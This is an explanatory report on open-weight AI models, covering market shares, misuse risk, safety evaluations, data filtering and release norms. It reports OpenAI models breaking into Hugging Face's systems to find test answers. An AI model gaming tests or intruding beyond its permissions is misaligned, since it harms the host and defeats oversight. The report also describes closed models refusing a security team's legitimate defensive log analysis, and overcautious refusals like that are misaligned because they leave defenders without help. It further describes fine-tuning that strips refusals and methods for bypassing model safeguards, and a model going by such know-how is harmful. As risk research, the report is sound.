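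In 2025 concentration began to rise again, this time around Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models together accounted for 14% of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues suggest a cycle in which a new technique spreads widely and then a new group of leaders emerges.

### Free weights do not automatically displace closed models

If open weights let newcomers challenge the leaders, customers should switch to the newcomers' models once those are good enough. Nagle and Yue (2025) tested this in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* using OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one account. Customers pay by the token, a word or part of a word.

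Closed models processed 80% of the tokens and earned more than 95% of the revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open models on average. Their advantage on benchmarks was only about 10%, and open models usually caught up within three to six months.

Some customers paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and did better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching these customers to the open model would have saved $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, or about 70% of total spending.

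That figure depends on heavy extrapolation, since OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market. It also accounts only for price and benchmark scores. Customers might reasonably pay more for reliable service or to avoid changing suppliers, and some distrust foreign models. But Nagle, quoted by MIT Sloan, says OpenRouter attracts people who are unusually willing to use open models, so closed models may have been even more dominant elsewhere.

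Open-weight models' share of use rose quickly in 2026. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway for AI models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens in April and 29% in June. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that their share of spending more than doubled in July. By August 22 they had reached a record 62% of tokens, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The investor Tunguz puts the share even higher for OpenRouter.

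| Service and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | About 20% | Under 5% |
| Vercel gateway, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel gateway, July 2026 | Not given | 8.6% |
| Vercel gateway, August 22, 2026 | 62% | Not given |
| OpenRouter, mid-2026 | 69.1% | Not given |

These figures show that customers will use open models at scale. They are weaker evidence about the leaders' income, because in June a token from an open-weight model on Vercel cost, on average, about a tenth as much as one from a closed model. Developers seem to be giving the cheaper models a lot of simple work. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes developers using them in place of expensive frontier models on easier tasks.

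Both gateways also attract programmers who can switch models easily. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) uses broader data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. Among businesses that paid for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, though Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

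### What Chinese developers gain

Chinese developers have gained the most ground by publishing weights. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attributed 17.1% of downloads to China and 15.8% to the United States, the first time China had been ahead.

This lead is real but less certain than it looks. Unaffiliated individuals and international online groups accounted for another 57.6% of downloads, so the comparison between countries covers less than half of the total. The ranking also has separate entries for groups that repackage other people's models, so it may credit a compressed copy of a Chinese or American model to an online group rather than to the country where the original was trained.

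Usage data from 2026 support the same conclusion. In June, DeepSeek's models processed 22.6% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, more than three-quarters of all open-weight use there. More than 90% of July's growth in open-weight spending went to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. Cheap open models had handled more and more work for months while earning little, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 began to bring in significant money.

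DeepSeek and Moonshot are newcomers compared with Google, so in one sense openness has helped challengers, though Alibaba was already one of China's largest technology companies. All three gained users by publishing their own models. Their success shows that a capable developer can use open weights to win a market quickly, but it is weaker evidence on whether people who download those weights will become able to build models themselves.

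The power these companies gain also has limits, since they cannot withdraw the copies that other people hold, but they can influence the next version. A business that has adapted its software to Qwen has some reason to choose Qwen again. If Alibaba stopped publishing new weights, that business would have to stay with an ageing model, pay for a closed one or change suppliers.

### Hosts, chips and data

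Cloud hosts gain customers from open weights, but not necessarily high profits. Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices of open models mainly to competition among the hosts, so customers keep most of the savings.

Chip makers are in a stronger position. Free weights reduce the price of using a model to roughly the cost of the computing power needed to run it, and that computing power still requires chips. If lower prices lead people to use much more AI, spending on chips may rise even as developers earn less from each answer.

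Computing power also limits who can use the best open models. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. The mean grew much faster because a few users were downloading very large models. Kimi K3 is almost 7,000 times as large as the median model downloaded in 2025.

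Some newcomers specialise in making large models easier to run, by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation) or converting the models to work on ordinary computers. Three such groups accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. This work gives small organisations an opening and reduces the hardware that everyone else needs. But these groups depend on other developers to train the models they repackage.

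Critics take these dependencies as evidence that openness mostly benefits the powerful. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) discusses the charge of "open washing", that companies call their models open while strengthening their own position. The charge fits companies that give away weights and sell whatever people need to use them. Download records support it less well, because Google, Meta and OpenAI lost most of their share of open-model downloads between 2021 and 2025, though they kept their data centres, private data and closed products.

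Private data may be the hardest advantage for a newcomer to match. Koch and colleagues note that few institutions can get medical records or the logs of self-driving cars. A start-up can download a driving model and, if it raises enough money, rent processors, but it has no access to the recordings Waymo has never published, and a competitor's private records may not be for sale at any price.

More people can now get a finished model, but a smaller share of downloads comes with the training data needed to rebuild or properly investigate the model. In 2022, 79.3% of the downloads Longpre and colleagues examined were of models with publicly available training data. By 2025, the figure was 39%.

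## Does open release help attackers more than defenders?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, including people who want to do harm. Whether a release helps attackers more than their targets depends on the kind of harm. Open image models have made it much easier to create sexual images of women without their consent, and the women can do little with the same models to protect themselves. In cybersecurity both sides gain, and it isn't yet clear from the evidence which gains more. Nobody has shown that an open model led to a biological attack, but defenders would have the hardest time catching up with that kind of attack.

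### What marginal risk measures

Marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do, depends on what the release is compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compares open models with both closed models and older technologies such as web search.

The same model can therefore add a lot of risk or hardly any. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of online fraud. The number of successful frauds that a release adds is

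1,000 × (success rate with the release − success rate without it)

| Situation | Success rate without the release | Success rate with it | Frauds added each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters otherwise have only a search engine | 2% | 5% | 30 |
| A similar model is already free to download | 4.8% | 5% | 2 |
| Fraudsters otherwise have only a search engine, but banks use the new model to catch them | 2% | 1% | −10 |

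In the last case the release reduces fraud, which is what supporters of openness expect to happen in cybersecurity.

Developers like to cite the middle case, but it can mislead. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises the success rate by 0.3 percentage points, each can truthfully say that its release adds only three frauds a year. Together, the ten releases raise the rate from 2% to 5% and add thirty frauds a year.

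Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reject the related excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is the right question for anyone writing a rule for many developers. But a single developer predicting the effect of one more release still needs the marginal figure, because refusing to publish does not remove the models people already have.

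### Six steps for judging a release

Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps and apply them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, criminal groups or states look for flaws they can exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of people they know or of celebrities |
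| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already use automated tools | People already use photo editors and face-swapping programs |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms coordinate to take down known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case in which an open model helped | Vast numbers of images and several incidents of clear harm |
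| 5. Ask how easily defenders can respond | They can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Nobody can withdraw the models, but sites can remove versions made for abuse |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and will invest in using them | Abusers may move to small or encrypted platforms |
| Judgement in early 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

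They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly covered some of the steps. They said this did not make the studies wrong. A study that shows a model can write a convincing scam email, for instance, doesn't show that the email would get past a spam filter.

Employees of organisations that favour open release, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, co-wrote the paper. Its judgement about sexual images is more persuasive because it went against their employers' position.

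Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The low rating for software flaws also depended on what models could do in early 2024 and on the assumption that defenders would have better tools than attackers. By the summer of 2026, both grounds for the rating had become doubtful.

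### The harm that open image models have done

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted publicly downloadable models adapted to produce pictures of a particular real person. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024, people had downloaded these models almost 15 million times.

The researchers then looked more closely at popular versions of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open model. They identified about 2,000 that depicted real people, and 96% of those depicted women. They found no sign that any of the women had consented. Some were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

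Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they could not say how many sexual pictures people made with these models. A download does not prove misuse, and one person may download many models. But the tags and descriptions suggest what many of the models were for. About 5,000 of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and some uploaders wrote that they had trained a model on sexual material. The count also leaves out privately shared models.

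Open weights clearly contributed to this. Adapting an image model now takes little data and only consumer hardware, and anyone who runs the adapted model at home can do so without a filter. Closed image generators usually check their output, which makes such pictures harder to get. Better open models also seem to have made the problem worse. Uploads rose sharply after Flux came out in August 2024, and by December 44% of the new small add-ons for Flux on Civitai depicted real people. The same ease of adaptation had let thousands of hobbyists contribute new artistic styles after Stable Diffusion's release.

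The victims gain almost nothing from open release. A woman cannot use Stable Diffusion to stop a stranger from making pictures of her, so she has to depend on the law and on the sites that host the models.

Those sites could do more to limit these models. Hugging Face bans depictions of people without their consent, but the researchers still found almost 200 such models there. Civitai bans sexual images of real people on its pages but did not clearly ban the models that produce them. Much of the supply comes from a few people, one of whom had uploaded 975 models, so banning the most active uploaders might help. Civitai had been stricter about images of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make child abuse material, and the researchers found no model on the site for making realistic pictures of minors.

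### Abuse material in LAION-5B

Open data can cause harm of its own. LAION-5B is a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images on the web, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained early versions on parts of it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse.

LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after child protection organisations helped it identify and remove 2,236 links. The new version is safer to start from, but it doesn't change old copies of the list or models that developers had already trained.

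The Stanford researchers could search the data only because LAION had published it, so the case counts partly in favour of openness. A company that collects billions of pictures privately may have the same problem, and outsiders would have no way to find out. But LAION could have checked its links against lists of known abuse material before the first release, when everyone would have received the corrected version.

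### Why driving data are less dangerous

The main known risk of a public driving dataset is to privacy. A recording can reveal that somebody was outside a particular clinic at a particular time. This harm mostly affects people who passed the car, and the publisher can reduce it by blurring the footage before release.

Blurred footage also gives an attacker very little to use. The danger with an image model is that it can make new pictures, including pictures of people who were never in the training data, whom a publisher cannot blur in advance. But copies of blurred footage last, and somebody may one day use better software to identify people the publisher thought were unrecognisable, so publishers need to blur more thoroughly than today's software requires.

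### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed published attempt to estimate the marginal risk of a language model before its release. The paper objects that developers usually test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, although an attacker can train the refusals away.

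Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They were simulating an attacker with technical experts and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They did not release the fine-tuned versions.

They then compared the altered models with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

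| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large improvement, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or no improvement |
| Compared with o3 | Slightly better on one of four internal tests and worse on the others | Worse on every test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Compared with human experts | Still worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | No measured baseline, but a professional would probably solve most of the tasks |

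SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model that could search the web. In cybersecurity, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the "High" level, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

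The researchers did not give the rival open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other weaknesses make it look less dangerous. The training examples were limited, most of the tests substituted harmless tasks for dangerous ones, and a determined group might find better methods later. OpenAI also stood to benefit from a reassuring answer, although SecureBio's results were broadly consistent with its own.

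The study is good evidence that publishing gpt-oss in August 2025 added little risk, but it is not evidence about later models. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued, and said developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models determines how long defenders have before an ability becomes available without safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. More recently, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute put the general gap at 4 to 8 months.

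In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how AISI used two kinds of test to reach the new estimate.

- On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.
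- In a simulated company network, an attack took 32 steps, which AISI thought would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse.

AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it had fewer simulated networks. Those networks also had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier to attack than a well-defended company's. But AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, and a real attacker might.

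Cost matters too, because an attacker can try many times if each attempt is cheap. A long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of these models, but a criminal could run it about 71 times for the price of one run with Claude.

Models released a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. The closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 represented some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had recorded when it tested them in April 2026. AISI warned against using its results to predict when open models would catch up, but if the lag stayed the same, they would have done so between August and November. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according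 to The Decoder. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks.

These results suggest that keeping a model closed gives defenders a little time. A software company can repair a serious flaw in a few months, and its customers can install the update, but a hospital with old equipment may need longer than that to get a budget approved.

### What defenders gain from open weights

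Defenders can use those months only if they have access to the closed model. Afterward, open weights give defenders some advantages that a closed service does not.

One benefit of releasing weights is that they help researchers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that weights let scientists look inside a model and repeat one another's experiments. Experiments on a closed model can't be repeated once the company retires it. Some research also needs a model without safety filters. For example, one group wanted to simulate how people behave online, including how they insult one another, and most closed models would have suppressed the insults. AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights.

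This is a strong argument for publishing some capable models, but a weaker one for publishing the most dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a lot from small models, and vetted access could let them study problems that appear only in large ones, as long as companies do not admit only friendly researchers.

Defenders can also use an open model when a closed one refuses to help. Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the best-known example.

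### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were apparently looking for answers to the tests they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

Hugging Face's security team then had to work out what the attackers had done. Fortune (2026) initially reported that the team had tried a closed American model, which Hugging Face did not name, and that the model's safeguards had blocked the work. In a later report, Hugging Face named Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. According to Brookings, the models did not distinguish between analyzing an exploit and launching one.

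The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries, according to The Stack. Hugging Face later advised other defenders to have ready a capable model that they could run themselves.

The advice is sensible because a company under attack can't wait several days for an AI provider to verify its identity. A model on the company's own machines also keeps working if the attack cuts the connection to outside services.

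But the case supports a narrower conclusion than some advocates draw from it. The closed models were capable of helping, but the team didn't have permission to use them that way. A closed developer could solve much of this problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. That would work for a company like Hugging Face, which any AI developer would recognise, but less well for a small firm abroad or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program.

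GLM-5.2 was useful because it did not refuse requests, and attackers value that too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test.

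Refusals are not a reliable barrier either. The same article reports that another organisation, FAR.AI, found hundreds of general methods for getting round the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' developers can at least block a method once they learn about it. A fair comparison between open and closed models should therefore assume that the closed model's safeguards sometimes fail.

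Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can. Delangue's argument fits large technology companies, which can deploy a new defence everywhere at once, while Papadatos's fits the many organisations that install updates late or not at all. The same open release could easily make Google safer and a rural hospital less safe.

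### Why some weaknesses are hard to repair

Shevlane and Dafoe's paper helps explain why the answer varies so much. They wrote it after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, when several researchers used arguments from computer security to defend immediate publication. In that field, people often publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe agreed that this practice usually helps defenders but doubted that the same would be true for AI.

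Shevlane and Dafoe used a set of questions to compare other fields, where the balance between attackers and defenders depends heavily on whether defenders can find a good solution and distribute it. Seger and colleagues later applied the same questions to open models.

| Published knowledge | Can defenders respond? |
|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually. The maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically |
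| A weakness in master-key locks | Only at great cost. Building owners would have to replace the locks one by one |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes. For some viruses, such as HIV, there is still no vaccine |
| How to enrich uranium | Hardly at all. The design of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better shelter |

AI misuse often exploits human habits, which are even harder to change than locks. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can fix. A program might detect the fake, but it would have to monitor everybody's calls and would sometimes flag real callers as fake. If the detector were public, attackers could also use it to practise avoiding detection.

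Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, because more capable attackers could have made the discovery themselves and less capable ones cannot use it. Published weights widen that zone to include people who can run and adapt a model but could never afford to train one. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker of this kind in their study of gpt-oss. A major government is probably outside the zone, since it can train its own models or steal someone else's. Keeping weights private is therefore more useful against criminal gangs and terrorists than against states.

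Shevlane and Dafoe concluded tentatively that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, so a publication that made misuse worse might still be worthwhile for its other benefits.

### Biology

Biology is the strongest case for attackers having the advantage. Amodei made this argument in his July post on Anthropic's website, and gave Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped COVID-19 vaccines into production, as an example of the best that defenders could hope for.

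AISI's figures for cybersecurity would be discouraging if they applied to biology. If open models follow closed ones by four to seven months, software companies have time to prepare, but that is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, and no one can develop one in advance without knowing which virus to expect. Governments can stockpile masks, monitor for outbreaks and check orders for genetic material without knowing the virus, but these defenses also take years to build.

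The main reply is that a lack of information may not be what stops people from making biological weapons, since they also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that language models did not give people significantly better access to the necessary information than the internet alone.

The 2024 studies tested much weaker models. AISI now reports that the best models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment has failed. Both are part of the practical skill that attackers were supposed to lack. But good advice does not replace hands-on training, and neither the 2024 studies nor AISI's tests show how much a novice could achieve with today's models. Özcan and colleagues note that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by mid-2025, but warn against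 treating this as proof of safety. They are right, because a rare and very destructive attack usually has no precedent.

The case for caution in biology depends less on evidence of past harm than on how bad a mistake would be, because the first clear evidence that open release favours attackers could be a pandemic. If it turns out to favour attackers in cybersecurity, companies will suffer more break-ins and improve their defences.

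### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Open release would be much safer if developers could publish models that lacked dangerous knowledge and could not easily recover it. The usual methods are applied after the model has already learned it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that current methods for removing such knowledge after training fail against a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

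O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the knowledge out from the beginning. They worked with biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so that they could publish their results. Their filtering had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words on a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and passed immediately.
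2. A small AI model read the remaining documents and decided which were really about the unwanted subject.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with suspicious terms, about 8% of the main collection.

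The filtered models performed much worse on the unwanted subject but about as well as unfiltered models on general tests. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about that subject, and they still performed worse on it than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, so a user adapting the model for another purpose would not undo the protection by accident.

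This was a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is not a great obstacle. The team's longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think the lack of good training material might hold an attacker back more than the cost of computing. The harmless substitute they used and its tests had cost their creators over $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. They admit that nobody knows how much an attacker would need.

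Filtering has other limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it, for instance through a search tool. Another safeguard helped with this, but none of the combinations survived fine-tuning and supplied information together.
- The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions. A larger model might work out missing facts from what it does know.
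- Filtering seems to work for precise facts, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or willing to help with a crime.

The gpt-oss study gives a further reason for caution. OpenAI had cut some of the biology-related material in gpt-oss's training data by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's ability in biology when they compared it with a similar model trained without the cut. Halving the material may be too little, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

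### Modules that developers can remove

Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest users. A laboratory that is developing a vaccine needs to know about viruses, and training a separate frontier model for it would be far too expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a possible solution from the company AE Studio and Anthropic. Their method, called GRAM, collects each kind of sensitive knowledge in a separate part of the model:

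1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject.
2. When the model reads ordinary text, training adjusts its general weights in the usual way.
3. When it reads about virology, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but training mainly adjusts the virology module. The general weights often stay fixed.
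4. After training, the developer can delete the module, and most of the specialised knowledge goes with it.

One training run with four modules yields 16 versions of the model, since each module can be present or absent. A developer could publish the version with no modules and offer the other versions only to approved laboratories. The developer would have to delete the modules from the published weights, because users could turn them back on if they were only disabled.

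Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. In a model with 800 million weights, deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as never training on that subject. The model also resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as one trained on filtered data, but a method that tried to erase knowledge after training did not. When the researchers removed half of the labels marking sensitive text, GRAM did better than filtering, which could be important in practice because nobody can label the whole internet correctly.

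They repeated the experiment with models of up to 5 billion weights. As models grew, deleting a module left them further behind a complete model of the same size. This is encouraging, but the larger models were still better in absolute terms than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to have lost. Absolute ability is what matters to an attacker, who cannot get the complete model.

Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never do so. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. They have not yet worked out how to turn a model that uses GRAM into an assistant that follows instructions. Some dangerous abilities may also depend so heavily on general knowledge that nobody can separate the two.

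Attack and defense skills are probably hardest to separate in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and correcting the program. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss usually failed at simulated attacks because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. A better all-round assistant would have fewer of these weaknesses and so be better at hacking, even if its developer had removed every text about hacking from its training data. Filtering and modules are more promising for biology, where a dangerous task may depend on particular facts and where defenders most need the help.

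Hedlin proposes that the United States develop safer open models and share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Sharing would matter because an attacker can choose among all the models available. If one company removes virology from its model and another publishes an equally capable model that still includes it, the attacker will download the second.

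## Can developers keep a common rule on openness?

When a developer withholds a model's weights, a rival can make that decision pointless by publishing an equally capable model. Developers have therefore tried since 2019 to agree on what to publish and when, and governments have added their own rules. Few of these arrangements changed what anyone released, and the clearest exceptions either delayed a release or applied to closed models.

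### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why restraint is hard to maintain even among people who all mean well. It considers groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. In the 1850s, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. One grazier, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, thinking that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

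Suppose *N* developers each have a model whose release would do more harm than good, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them releases it is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With twenty developers, it is 88%. This happens even though no developer in the example is greedy or reckless and they are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the idea comes from auctions, where all the other bidders may think the winner paid too much.

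The problem gets worse over time because developers face the same choice with every generation of models. If the chance that all ten hold back a harmful model is 35% each time, the chance that they hold back five in a row is about 0.5%.

An agreement that needs every developer's consent can fail because one developer misjudges it. If ten developers must all sign a sound agreement, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the agreement fails 65% of the time. An agreement among most developers is easier to reach, but the others can still publish.

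### What could lift the curse

Developers could try to settle their differences by sharing their evidence and talking, but Bostrom and colleagues note that this is not always practical, since the evidence may be dangerous to spread and well-informed people can still disagree.

A developer can also raise its own standard for release without consulting the others. It should ask what would follow if it were the only one in favour of release, because its decision matters only in that case. In the paper's example, each developer's estimate of a release's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, and four developers each publish whenever their own estimate is above zero, the harmful release happens about half the time. The best policy for a group of four is for each developer to publish only when its estimate is above 1. The chance of the harmful release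 then falls to about 9%. A release worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time, because only one developer has to favour it.

Finally, developers can accept a group's decision even when they disagree with it, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". If ten developers vote, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority will wrongly favour release about once in 6,800 votes. American microbiologists did something similar in mid-1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. AI companies would find this harder than academics did, since a company that pauses can lose customers. They might also need legal protection, because competitors who jointly withhold a product can look like a cartel. The Manhattan Institute says American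 labs are already asking Congress for an antitrust exemption to let them cooperate on security threats.

Some people reject the idea of a common rule. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues add that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that past scholars were too deferential for other reasons. The essay's objection is persuasive for datasets and ordinary models. KITTI's creators didn't need their rivals' approval, and if releasing the dataset had been a mistake, the damage would have been small. The objection is much weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, since the harm from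 one bad release could outweigh the benefits of many good ones.

### Shared errors, private gains and models already public

The 65% figure depends on developers making errors independently, but developers read the same papers and run similar tests. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful release would drop to 10%. If they made the same judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance would be about 38%.

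Shared errors also undermine voting, the best remedy. When all ten developers are wrong together, a vote is no better than a single opinion, so the harmful release wins one time in 10 instead of one in 6,800. Common testing standards can cause such errors. They stop a careless developer from relying on a bad test, but if the standard test misses a danger, every developer misses it. Independent evaluators with different methods would help.

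Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone acts for the common good. Suppose instead that a release earns a developer $100 million and causes $1 billion of harm, $20 million of it to the developer. The developer still gains $80 million, so it may publish even though it has judged the harm correctly. Sharing evidence with it will not change that incentive. To make waiting the better choice for the developer, a penalty for publishing or a reward for waiting must be worth more than $80 million.

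Even if the hope of profit only makes developers interpret ambiguous tests slightly too favorably, so that *p* rises from 10% to 25%, the chance that at least one of the ten publishes rises to 94%. Developers can gain from releasing a model without selling it, as the Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* observes of Meta's open Llama models.

Rivals may also hurry to match one another. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Three days later, according to the Atlantic Council, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish its weights too, although it had kept its earlier Max models closed.

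If a similar model is already public, another release adds little risk, so the first release matters most. The R Street Institute thinks policymakers should ask whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. That is a sensible question, but the answer depends on how similar the new model is to the public one, and the developer that wants to publish usually makes that comparison.

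### From GPT-2 to the Seoul commitments

Between 2019 and 2024, developers and researchers made five notable attempts to set a common norm on openness. An attempt made a difference if it changed what a developer published or when.

| Attempt | Who made it | What they promised or proposed | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release, 2019 | OpenAI alone | Publish larger versions in steps and look for misuse in between | Delayed the full model by nine months |
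| Publication recommendations, 2021 | Partnership on AI | Describe and review the possible harms of research | None that anyone has shown |
| Call for release norms, 2022 | Four Stanford researchers | A board to review requests for access | No shared board followed |
| Deployment principles, 2022 | Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs | Prohibit misuse, reduce unintended harm, work with others | Little, since they described existing practice |
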